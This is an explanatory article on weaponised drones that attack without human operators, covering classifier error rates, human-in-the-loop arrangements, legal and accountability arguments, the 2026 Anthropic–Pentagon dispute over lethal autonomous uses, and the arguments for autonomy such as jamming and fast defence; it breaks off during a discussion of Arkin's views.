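# Weaponised drones that run without human operators: accident risk and the case for keeping people in control

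## How a drone can find and attack targets without an operator

Weaponised drones that run without human operators are uncrewed aircraft that search for and attack targets without a person confirming the choice. They are a type of autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons are older than modern AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) includes among them missiles that home in on enemy radars and long-range anti-ship missiles that pick out one vessel from a group. The war between Russia and Ukraine has brought a similar ability to cheap drones with a camera and a small computer on board, partly because jamming the radio link to an operator does not stop a drone that can attack without it.

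A drone that attacks without an operator can kill people whom nobody meant to attack, and people disagree about what to do about this. Some want a person to approve each attack, some would let the drones attack without approval, and others would allow that only within limits that people set before launch. All three groups make assumptions about what the drone does between launch and impact.

### The fixed loop

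Before launch, its users give the drone an area to search and a category of object to attack, such as tanks. The drone then flies to the area. It may steer by satellite signals or by comparing the ground below with stored images. Tomahawk cruise missiles already used image comparison in the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. Over the area, the camera feeds pictures to a classifier, which is software trained to recognise a given category of object in sensor data. The classifier gives each object in view a score, which is higher the more closely the object resembles the training examples. If the score passes a threshold, the drone attacks. Otherwise, it flies on and the camera supplies the next picture.

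Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* reduces such a cycle to a mock computer program with three commands between "Start" and "End": "Find a human", "Kill the human", "Repeat". The program never reaches "End", because "Repeat" always leads back to the first command. It also has no step for checking whether the last attack was a mistake or whether the fighting has stopped. This makes it a fixed loop, a programmed cycle that a machine follows without judging whether to continue. A real machine running one stops when somebody stops it, or when it breaks, hits something or runs out of fuel or ammunition.

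After a Russian attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026, Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technologies, described a working example, the Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design. According to his account in Channel 24's *Київ обстрілюють фактично "куди попало" на основі автономної системи наведення "Шахедів"*, if electronic defences hide the target, the drone's standard flight program keeps it searching until it runs out of fuel. Under a different guidance algorithm, he said, the drone may strike practically at random.

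A Shahed drone destroys itself when it attacks, as does a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles an area until it finds or is given a target. Each of these drones can search repeatedly but attack only once, so the number of attacks depends on how many drones people launch.

None of this needs general AI, meaning AI that can handle most intellectual tasks a person can. The classifier only has to sort images into "tank" and "not a tank". The military analyst Oleksii Hetman, in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, describes the AI in drones as a computing system that compares camera images with preloaded examples and adjusts the engines and control surfaces to fly at whatever matches. He says it does not "understand" the situation as an operator does. This narrow task needs little computing power. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three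 in Ukraine*, investigators have found in Russian wreckage a consumer minicomputer that retails from $249 and whose usual buyers include students and start-ups. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, puts the cost of one board used in Russian autonomous systems at about $100.

The software is cheap because it is built for a narrow task, but this also limits what it can detect. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that autonomous systems do exactly what they are programmed to do and cannot use common sense when circumstances change. For example, a classifier trained only to recognise tanks would identify an abandoned tank but not the children climbing on it, whose presence would give a soldier a reason to hold fire. Scharre grants that a future general AI might take the wider context into account, but he expects it to bring other and possibly more serious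 dangers.

### Thresholds and rare targets

Somebody has to set the threshold, which is the lowest score at which the drone attacks. If it is low, the drone will attack a tank half hidden under trees, but also some tractors and lorries that look a little like tanks. Raising it stops the drone from attacking most of the tractors, but also makes it fly past the half-hidden tank. Because changing the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, developers need a better classifier or clearer pictures to reduce both.

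A classifier's accuracy depends partly on its training examples, and some weapons are trained on far more footage than others. The maker of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, advertises training on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that these would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, and they ask whether that is enough for a weapon meant to destroy vehicles and probably kill the people inside. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites a weapons expert at the defence analysis company Janes, who says that Ukraine's Hornet drone was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. More footage helps, but Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, judges in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) that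 automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors.

How much damage a given error rate does depends on what is in the area. Suppose that, over many flights, drones looking for tanks pass over 100 tanks and 9,900 other vehicles. Suppose also that at a middling threshold the classifier matches 90% of the tanks and wrongly matches 1.6% of the other vehicles. The 1.6% is only a plausible example of an error rate that sounds low. It comes from The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), which gives it as the false-alarm rate of a Ukrainian network that detects drones by their sound. The rates used for the other two rows, 60% and 0.2% for the high threshold and 98% and 5% for the low one, are invented to show the direction of the effect.

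| Threshold | Tanks matched | Tanks missed | Other vehicles matched | Share of matches that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 40 | 20 | 25% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 158 | 64% |
| Low | 98 | 2 | 495 | 83% |

At the middle setting, the classifier recognises 90% of the tanks and mistakes only 1.6% of the other vehicles for tanks. About 64% of its matches are still false, because 1.6% of 9,900 other vehicles is about 158, while 90% of 100 tanks is 90. If a single-use drone meets these vehicles in random order and attacks the first match, the chance that it destroys something other than a tank is also about 64%.

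Now send the same drones, with the same threshold, over an area where half of the 10,000 vehicles are tanks. They match 4,500 tanks and 80 other vehicles, so fewer than 2% of the matches are false. The software has not changed at all. In general, if *p* is the share of real targets among the objects in view, *d* the share of real targets that the classifier matches and *f* the share of other objects that it wrongly matches, then false matches outnumber true ones whenever

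*f* × (1 − *p*) > *d* × *p*.

With the middle figures, this happens when fewer than about one in 57 vehicles is a tank, which is common on a road behind the front or in a town.

The sum also shows why a successful trial can be weak evidence of safety. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* reports that in September 2026 Ukraine ran tests in which each drone had to detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. Such a test measures *d*, how often the drone finds a target that is there. To measure *f*, testers would have to fly the drone over many things it should not attack. To predict the share of wrongful attacks, they would also need *p*, which varies from place to place. Even then, the sum assumes that errors are random. If the classifier mistakes a common model of tractor for a tank, every drone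 with the same software will repeat the mistake under similar conditions.

### In, on and out of the loop

The consequences of a false match depend on the human operator's role. Scharre distinguishes three arrangements. A drone with the same camera, classifier and threshold can illustrate all three if only the step after a match changes.

With a person in the loop, the drone sends the picture to an operator and attacks only if the operator approves. Otherwise it resumes the search. In the example, the operator would be sent all 158 false matches, which would do no harm so long as the operator recognised and rejected them.

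With a person on the loop, the drone starts its attack as soon as it has a match, and the attack goes ahead unless the operator watching it calls it off. Scharre notes that a failure will take some time to correct, because the signal takes time to travel and the operator must first understand that something is wrong. If the drone needs five seconds to strike and the operator needs ten to understand what the picture shows, the operator cannot stop the attack in time.

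When everyone is out of the loop, the drone attacks and nobody can watch it or stop it in time. Scharre compares this to a thermostat that runs while its owner is away, where the owner learns how it performed after coming home. A drone can also switch between settings in flight. If the radio link fails while an operator is supervising and the program lets the attack continue, the operator is then out of the loop.

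These terms are common in military debate, but according to Outlook India (2026) they are not universally agreed legal classes, and their usage varies. For Scharre, a person in the loop approves what the machine proposes. The American military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, uses the phrase for systems in which "a human initiates actions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also describes future systems in which AI initiates actions "with human monitoring", which is close to what Scharre means by on the loop.

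### Drones that look alike

A person controls a remotely piloted drone up to the strike. Software may steady the flight or draw a box around a vehicle on the screen, but the operator finds the target and either flies the drone into it or releases the weapon. This is still the usual method in the war in Ukraine. *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry counted 200,218 successful drone strikes in June 2026 alone.

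In last-mile autonomy, an operator picks the target and software steers the final seconds of the attack, even if the radio link drops. Small piloted attack drones hit their targets 10 to 20% of the time without the software and 70 to 80% with it, according to The Decoder's summary of a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Ukraine's ministry says its AI-guided strikes rose tenfold during 2026. The classifier problem is milder here because a person has already looked at the object, but the software can still lose track of the target and steer at something else.

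A drone that picks its own target receives only an area to search and a category of target to attack. Teslova reports that Ukraine can use Hornet drones in a similar way, launching hundreds towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, with AI directing them onto Russian military targets as they find them.

The label "last-mile" sometimes obscures this difference. Wood and colleagues apply it both to weapons that take over when communications fail and to weapons that make the final selection themselves within parameters that people have set. Only the second kind necessarily chooses the particular object to attack. The Molfar study similarly distinguishes automatic lock-on that continues after a lost link from weapons that search for and choose their own targets.

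An observer on the ground cannot tell a last-mile drone from one that chooses its own target. Hindustan Times points out that the two can share the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in the software and in whether a person made the final decision. Investigators will often have to prove which kind was used from the wreckage, if the computer survives and they can read it.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

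The United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross define autonomous weapons in nearly the same words. The American military's directive on autonomy in weapons covers any weapon that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The January 2023 version expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). A drone with a person on the loop is therefore an autonomous weapon under the directive, just like a drone with nobody watching. American policy also does not require a person in the loop, although it is commonly misread as doing so (Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025).

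The Red Cross also defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention. It says the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The user does know the target profile, a set of features such as heat, shape, movement or speed. The weapon compares its sensor readings with this profile and treats a match as a target.

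Neither definition makes clear what counts as a "target". Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) calls a Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 a less comprehensive form of autonomy, because operators chose a petrol station as the target area and software chose only the point to hit. A specialist cited by Hindustan Times calls the targeting fully autonomous. Whether people or software selected the target depends on whether the target was the station itself or an object inside it.

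Reliable counts do not exist, but Salon reports that drones with AI targeting or guidance make up only a small percentage of the millions both sides have deployed. Most drones are therefore still piloted remotely, and those with last-mile autonomy are a fast-growing minority. Drones that pick their own targets are rarer still. Neither side had fielded the most advanced systems in large numbers by September 2026, although Kryzhanivska reports that by December some Russian designs could find, select and strike a target without an operator.

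## The case for a person approving each attack

People who want an operator to approve each attack accept that operators make mistakes. They argue mainly that a mistake does less damage when the drone needs approval before it attacks again. They also argue that the law of war requires judgements that a classifier cannot make, that somebody should be accountable for each death, and that nobody can predict modern software's behaviour well enough to let it control a weapon.

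### The operator as a fail-safe

Scharre describes the operator as a fail-safe, which limits the damage after another part of the system has gone wrong. Requiring approval will not always prevent the first error, because an operator may not realise that a weapon is failing until it has hit the wrong target. But it can prevent a second, because the weapon cannot attack again until the operator agrees. Scharre's example is the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft even though people were in the loop. Its crews then halted it before the errors could multiply.

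Scharre calls the harm that a failing system can do before someone corrects it, or before it stops by itself, its damage potential. For a weapon, this depends on:

- inherent hazard, which is how much harm a wrong attack can do. A 2,000-pound bomb is more hazardous than a taser, and a weapon that targets people is more hazardous to civilians than one that targets only tanks or radars.
- the time between the failure and its correction.
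- the speed at which the weapon makes its attacks.
- magazine depth, which is the amount of ammunition on board.
- reach, which is the area that the weapon can cover.

A simple formula, which is not Scharre's own, shows how time, speed and magazine depth work together. If a drone carries *M* munitions, attacks *r* times a minute and goes uncorrected for *t* minutes after it begins to fail, then

wrong attacks = the smaller of *M* and *r* × *t*.

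This simplification assumes that every attack after the failure is wrong, and it leaves out hazard and reach. Hazard determines how much harm each wrong attack does, and a longer reach gives the drone more chances to come across something it should not attack.

For example, a drone might carry four munitions and attack every five minutes, so that *r* is 0.2 attacks per minute, when its classifier starts to mistake tractors for tanks. With a person in the loop, the operator might wrongly approve the first tractor, see the wreckage and refuse the next request five minutes later. The failure would then last five minutes and cause 0.2 × 5 = 1 wrong attack. With a person on the loop who needs ten minutes to notice the problem and halt the drone, it would cause 0.2 × 10 = 2. With no link at all, an eight-hour flight would leave time for 96 attacks, but the drone would run out of munitions after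 four.

Approval has less of an advantage over supervision when attacks are far apart. If the supervisor could halt this drone within five minutes, it would make one wrong attack whether a person approved each attack or only supervised. If it attacked every minute, a ten-minute delay in halting it would leave time for ten attacks, and supervision would help no more than if the link to the drone were broken.

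The result also depends on what the operator can see. An operator who recognises the tractor in the first picture prevents even the first wrong attack, but one who never learns what the drone hit may approve three more. Scharre similarly argues that a steering wheel and brake in a self-driving car are useful to an attentive person at low speed, but give an inattentive person only the illusion of control in dense traffic at motorway speed.

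He recommends that people and machines share the decision whenever possible, but he does not conclude that human approval must be compulsory. He notes that defences against mass missile attacks may have to react faster than a person can.

### Four weapons that attack radars

Scharre tests the argument on four weapons that attack enemy radars and could all carry the same sensor and targeting software. They differ in whether a person picks the particular radar and whether the weapon can attack more than once. The HARM missile and the Harpy loitering munition exist, but the two reusable drones were hypothetical when he wrote in 2016.

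| Weapon | Who or what picks the radar | Time in the air | Wrong attacks before someone can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A person, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy loitering munition | Software, during the flight | More than 2.5 hours | One for each Harpy already in the air |
| Reusable drone that asks for approval | A person, during the flight | Hours, depending on the design | One |
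| Reusable drone that does not ask | Software, during the flight | 8 to 24 hours, depending on the design | As many as it has missiles |

A HARM whose software mistakes a civilian radar for a military one would hit it only if the radar lay within the small area the missile can sense during its short flight. A Harpy has hours to come across such a radar, and its users may be unable to call it back. A drone that asks for approval can search just as widely, but before attacking it sends its controllers a picture of the radar and its surroundings. If they approve the wrong target, they lose one missile and can refuse the next request. Without the approval step, the drone could keep attacking civilian radars until it ran out of missiles.

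Many of the cheap drones in Ukraine are single-use like the Harpy, so for each of them *M* is one and approval can only prevent the first error. Approval does more for a group, because four Harpies launched together can make as many wrong attacks as a drone with four missiles. If each attack needed approval, an operator who saw the first Harpy hit a civilian radar could refuse the other three.

Someone launching a HARM can consider whether the particular radar it will attack stands in a town, while someone launching a Harpy can only judge whether attacking radars in that area is acceptable in general. Because a reusable drone can return, commanders can send it on patrol before any fighting has begun. Scharre warns that if such a drone attacks without a person's approval, its software could in effect make the decision to start hostilities.

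### Judgements that the law calls for

Scharre's argument is about safety and deliberately leaves the law aside. The legal argument starts from the rules that apply to any use of force in war, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists as distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction means telling civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives. Proportionality means weighing the military value of an attack against the likely harm to civilians. Precautions include checking that the target is what the attacker believes it to be.

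A classifier solves only part of this problem, as the example of the children on the abandoned tank showed. A developer could add a second classifier that detects people nearby, but the drone would then have to weigh harm to those people against the value of destroying the tank, which may be high during an enemy advance and close to nothing an hour after a ceasefire. Wood and Rebera (2026) write in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a system may correctly identify combatants who may lawfully be attacked and still miss reasons for sparing them. They argue that developers cannot train a system on every factor that might matter.

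Weapons that target people pose a further risk because a soldier can stop being a lawful target within seconds. The ICRC (2026) warns that using them could endanger wounded, sick or surrendering combatants and violate the ban on giving "no quarter", which means refusing to spare people who surrender. A man with a rifle on his back and his hands half raised may still match a target profile built from shape, heat and movement.

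Scharre separates three jobs that people do in an attack: operating the weapon, judging whether the attack is right, and acting as the fail-safe. Better software can take over the first job but not the other two. He illustrates all three with an American attack on a mobile radar in Serbia on 17 April 1999. The crew of an F-15E launched a guided weapon at coordinates from their headquarters and steered it using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar.

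People had wrongly approved that target before launch. The church survived because somebody looked again just before impact. One incident cannot show how often operators notice such errors, and their record is mixed, but it shows why supporters want approval as late as possible.

The legal argument is weaker where there are no civilians. Scharre thinks militaries could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully against military vehicles or under the sea, if they restricted the time and area tightly enough. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, which the ICRC published in 2025, calls for new binding rules that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. These rules would not necessarily require a person to approve every attack.

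### Somebody to answer for the result

Requiring approval also makes it clear who decided to attack. The Russian drone sent to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had no link to an operator. Its users had programmed it to destroy propane tanks, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the users had chosen "a target category, not a victim". He argues that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. A court is therefore unlikely to convict a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it.

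Others answer that existing law already covers such cases, because whoever launches a weapon remains responsible for what it does. Scharre agrees that the user is responsible. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that when jamming cuts the drone's communications link, nobody can verify what it detected or attacked, even afterwards.

Human approval of each attack would leave better evidence, provided that the military keeps a record of the picture the operator saw, the time of the decision and the name of the person who made it. This would help investigators whichever side is right about the law. Human approval would not hold everyone who might share the blame accountable. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants a treaty with enforceable duties for states, and liability for the companies that build the systems.

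### Software that nobody can fully predict

Developers cannot find and correct all of a modern classifier's errors by testing it before launch. Wood and Rebera call software opaque when people can see what goes in and what comes out but not how one leads to the other. A large classifier contains too many connections for anyone to check, and part of its program comes from the training examples. Developers may also retrain it every few weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version.

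Wood and Rebera give the example of a security service whose software flags an unarmed person as a threat. An officer who has to decide what happens next looks at the video, sees no weapon and leaves the person alone. If the same software controls an autonomous weapon, the mistake leads to an attack. The weapon's users could not have guarded against this with a special rule, because they did not know the software would make that mistake.

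A higher threshold may not help either. Scharre describes a 2015 study of neural networks, the kind of software behind most modern classifiers. The networks generally recognised objects as well as people did, but they identified patterns that looked like static or wavy lines as animals or objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. A threshold of 99% would have let these errors through. Newer networks may not make the same mistakes, but the study shows that a classifier can be very confident when a person would see at once that it is wrong. This is a reason to have a person look at the picture, since the operator and the software are less likely to make the same mistake.

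Even conventional software with written rules can surprise its makers. When eight American F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. The developers knew about the date line, but their tests had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

Scharre cautions against simply calling such systems unpredictable, because they may behave safely under most conditions, but nobody can confirm that they will do so under all conditions. The ICRC (2021) likewise bases its concern on how hard it is to anticipate and limit the effects of autonomous weapons. Wood and Rebera are more permissive than supporters of approval. They think people with good judgement and enough knowledge of an opaque system can use it responsibly, even when it has some autonomy. They would accept that a person must exercise judgement,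 but not necessarily before every attack.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's reply

In 2026 the question of whether AI is reliable enough to attack without a person led to a dispute between the American military and one of its suppliers, Anthropic. The American company makes Claude, a general-purpose AI model that works mainly with language. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

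Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained the refusal on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that without proper oversight such weapons could not match the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. He called the partially autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital. He did not rule out fully autonomous ones permanently, saying they might prove critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. According to Amodei, the Pentagon did not accept the offer.

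His position is also narrower than a demand that a person approve each attack. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people "out of the loop entirely". A weapon that attacks by itself while somebody watches might fall outside that definition, although the Pentagon's directive counts it as autonomous.

The Pentagon replied that the decision was not Anthropic's to make. At a meeting on 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the military. Three days later he wrote publicly that the military must have full access to the models for every lawful purpose, and accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that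 lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

Pentagon officials also had practical objections. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had told him the military would have to call it in real time to get an exception. Amodei (2026) answered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the restrictions covered broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no part in operational decisions. Scientific American reports that another official complained of a "considerable gray area" around the restrictions and said negotiating individual uses was unworkable. Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control responded that the definition of an autonomous weapon, at least, is narrow enough to be manageable.

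These replies concern who should decide when a weapon is reliable enough, and none disputes Amodei's judgement that the models are too unreliable. The military was not openly claiming a right to leave people out. It said that humans made the final decisions when it used AI tools in the conflict with Iran, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. However, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 apparently removed a requirement concerning the operators of autonomous weapons.

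The courts have not settled the dispute. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. It found that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a different law. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic could build its restrictions into Claude through training, so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage" when the military needed it. The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for a company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

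Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the two courts could disagree because they applied different laws. The district court read its statute as requiring a hostile motive, while the appeals court required only a reasonable concern about the risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Neither ruling decided whether a person must approve an attack.

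For cheap drones, Anthropic's refusal matters mainly as a developer's assessment of its own product. These drones do not need a model like Claude, so the refusal does not keep them under human control. The assessment carries some weight because Anthropic risked losing a large customer by saying its models were unfit for this use, although Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for publicity.

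### What approval must include

One objection is that approval can become a formality. An operator who approves every attack the system proposes is technically in the loop but does not prevent any of them. Wood and Rebera list several ways this can happen. Operators may not understand the system, be able to follow everything it does or intervene quickly enough. They may also suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Many supporters therefore ask for meaningful human control, a disputed standard under which people must understand, limit and be able to stop a weapon's use of force. For approval to be more than a formality, the operator needs at least time, information and the power to refuse.

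The operator needs enough time to examine the picture and reach a decision. Scharre notes that a person working with a chess computer can improve its play in a slow game, but adds nothing and may introduce errors when each player has only 30 to 60 seconds. The time needed for a drone depends on the picture and on the number of requests. The classifier in the earlier example made 248 matches at its middle threshold, 158 of them false. At 30 seconds for each match, one operator would need just over two hours. If all the requests arrived within 20 minutes, the operator would have about five seconds for each.

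The operator also needs information that does not come only from the classifier. A label reading "tank, 94%" gives only the classifier's output. A picture of the object and its surroundings lets the operator judge independently whether it is a tank, and a report on the previous strike may show that the classifier has begun to fail. Scharre's claim that a person in the loop can stop a failing weapon likewise assumes that the operator knows enough to make an informed decision and that approval is not merely "pro forma".

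The power to refuse means that the drone does not attack if the operator says no or does not answer. If it attacks unless somebody objects within a few seconds, the operator is only on the loop, whatever the military calls the arrangement. Commanders must also treat refusals as a normal part of the work. In the example, a perfect operator would refuse all 158 false matches, while one who refused only a tenth of the requests would let through at least 133 of those false matches. A military could therefore check whether its operators were making real decisions by recording refusals and reviewing a sample of the pictures afterwards.

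The weapons officer over Serbia had only about nine seconds to decide after the picture became clearer. That was enough because he was watching one weapon, could see the building himself and could steer the weapon away. An operator with forty drones and a screen full of boxes might need far longer.

Approval also requires a link that carries a picture of the target to the operator and the operator's decision back to the drone. Scharre points out that the picture needs relatively little bandwidth, and that controllers in nearby aircraft could use short-range radio. If the enemy jams the short-range link too, a drone that needs approval has to abandon the attack.

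## The case for letting drones attack without an operator

If a drone has to abandon its attack when it loses contact with its operator, the enemy can protect a tank by jamming the link. People who would let drones attack without approval start from this weakness, and add that operators are dying at the front, some threats arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot, and an enemy may not accept the same restraint. Some also believe machines could break the laws of war less often than soldiers do.

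### What jamming justifies

A jammer drowns out the radio signals between drone and operator, so the operator loses the picture, the controls or both. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow points out that long-range drones send large amounts of data through military satellites and radio systems, which limits how many a country can fly at once. He expects those satellites to be among the first targets in a large war between industrial powers. A drone that needs no link to an operator avoids these problems.

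How much autonomy jamming justifies depends on where it begins. Suppose a jammer blocks the link within 500 metres of a tank. An operator can pick out the tank from 800 metres, approve the attack and let the software steer the rest of the way. The drone needs last-mile autonomy but doesn't choose the target. If the jamming covers the last 30 kilometres, the operator never sees the tank. The drone must turn back, fly to a place its users chose before launch, or choose a target itself. The second option is enough for a fixed target such as a bridge. Jamming therefore supports letting drones choose their own targets mainly when the target moves and the link fails before anyone can find it.

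Drones that choose their own targets are still rare, but Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly do so when jamming prevents direct control. But jamming can also mislead a drone that needs no operator. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead, and Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, the Latvian military discussed a theory that the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly after jamming confused them.

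Operators can also keep the link by using a fibre-optic drone, which trails a thin glass cable that carries the picture to the operator and the commands back. Radio jamming cannot break this link, and the cable gives off no radio signal that would reveal the operator's position. However, the drone can fly only as far as the cable reaches, the spool adds weight, and the cable can snag or snap.

A relay is another drone, an aircraft or a ground station that passes on the radio signal. It can carry the signal over a hill, and because it is closer to the attacking drone than the operator is, its signal is harder to jam. The enemy can still destroy the relay or place a strong jammer beside the target. Fibre-optic cables and relays let an operator approve attacks in many places where an ordinary radio link would fail. They help least with attacks far behind the front, where the cable is too short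 and the signal needs more relays, any of which could be lost.

### Operators as targets

Since 2024, Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, has hunted Ukrainian forces well behind the front. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, according to a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. Another brigade lost most of its vehicles, launch sites, antennas and communications equipment. Wounded soldiers now wait 24 to 72 hours for evacuation, and an American veteran fighting in Ukraine said a friend lost a leg to a treatable shrapnel wound because of the delay.

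The 70% loss was one brigade's report of one week, so it does not show how dangerous the work usually is. But Ukraine struggles to replace the people it loses. When Mykhailo Fedorov took office as defence minister, he said that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that two million men of military age were evading mobilisation. Front-line units have 50 to 60% of the soldiers they are supposed to have, and some have only 30%. An army this short of people has good reason to want drones that need fewer crews near the front.

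Supporters of autonomy see a moral case for it as well as a military one, because they think a government should take its soldiers out of danger if it can. But a government can move operators to safety and still leave the decision to them, since an operator in a distant city can approve an attack as well as one in a trench, as long as the link to the drone holds. Fedorov's own near-term goal was to let operators control drones from anywhere in the country, with full autonomy to follow later.

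Autonomy would also save labour, but a drone that needs an operator's approval to attack can save most of it too. If a drone flies itself for eight hours and sends its operator four pictures that each take 30 seconds to check, it needs two minutes of the operator's attention. One person could in principle handle many such drones, unless several needed approval at once.

### Attacks too fast to approve

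Some attacks happen too fast for an operator to approve every response. Suppose ten missiles appear at once, 15 seconds from impact, and an operator needs five seconds to approve each interception. The operator can approve only three, and the other seven get through. Adding operators would help only if they could divide the missiles among themselves without losing more time.

Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone avoids this delay by finding and destroying incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that during a mass attack, requiring approval could lead to more civilian and military deaths than letting a supervised system fire under rules that people set beforehand.

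Interceptors are the strongest case for this position because of what they attack. An interceptor usually aims at an uncrewed machine in a part of the sky where there should be few civilian aircraft. The share of real targets among the objects in view (*p* in the earlier formula) is therefore high, so few matches are false. Waiting is also immediately dangerous, since the missile will hit something. When a drone searches for tanks along a busy road, *p* is much lower, and a 30-second delay will often mean only a missed chance to attack, although people can die if the tank is firing.

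Having many targets to check is a different problem from having little time to respond. Avengers, a Ukrainian AI system that searches video from drones and cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, which people then check. At 30 seconds each, checking them all would take 100 hours, a week's work for three people. Targets do not arrive evenly, and The Cipher Brief's main worry is that tired analysts may begin to approve whatever the system shows them. An army can reduce that risk by adding analysts and giving them more rest, but neither would give it more time to stop an incoming missile. The Cipher Brief therefore recommends keeping human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions and using supervised autonomy for fast defence.

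### An enemy that does not wait

Britain's 2025 strategic defence review said that the country's competitors "are unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards", in a passage that a member of parliament quoted in an exchange published by Westminster Brief. If two drone units fight and one waits 30 seconds for an operator's approval while the other attacks immediately, the one that waits may lose its drones and crews first. Each side then has a reason to stop requiring approval, even if both would have preferred that neither did.

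An agreement could in theory remove that reason, but each side would need to know that the other was keeping to it. Inspectors could not tell from the outside whether a drone waits for approval, because the difference is in the software. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin doubts that anyone could enforce a ban, and compares it to Pope Innocent II's ban on the crossbow in 1139. Sparrow, by contrast, writes that if competition drives countries to build these weapons, a treaty may be the only way to stop them.

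The argument also holds only if removing the operator gives an army an advantage. In the earlier example, 64% of the classifier's matches were false at the middle threshold. An army that removed the operator there would waste nearly two thirds of its attacks on tractors and lorries, while an enemy that kept a competent operator would save those drones for tanks. Speed is more useful when the classifier is accurate or most of the objects in view are real targets. Armies also remain bound by the laws of war when their enemies ignore them, so competition cannot justify a weapon that its users cannot direct at lawful targets.

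### Would a machine behave better than a soldier?

Arkin's ethical argument does not depend on what an enemy does. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that autonomous machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than human soldiers. He did not expect the machines to be perfect, but he considered soldiers' conduct poor enough for a machine to improve on.

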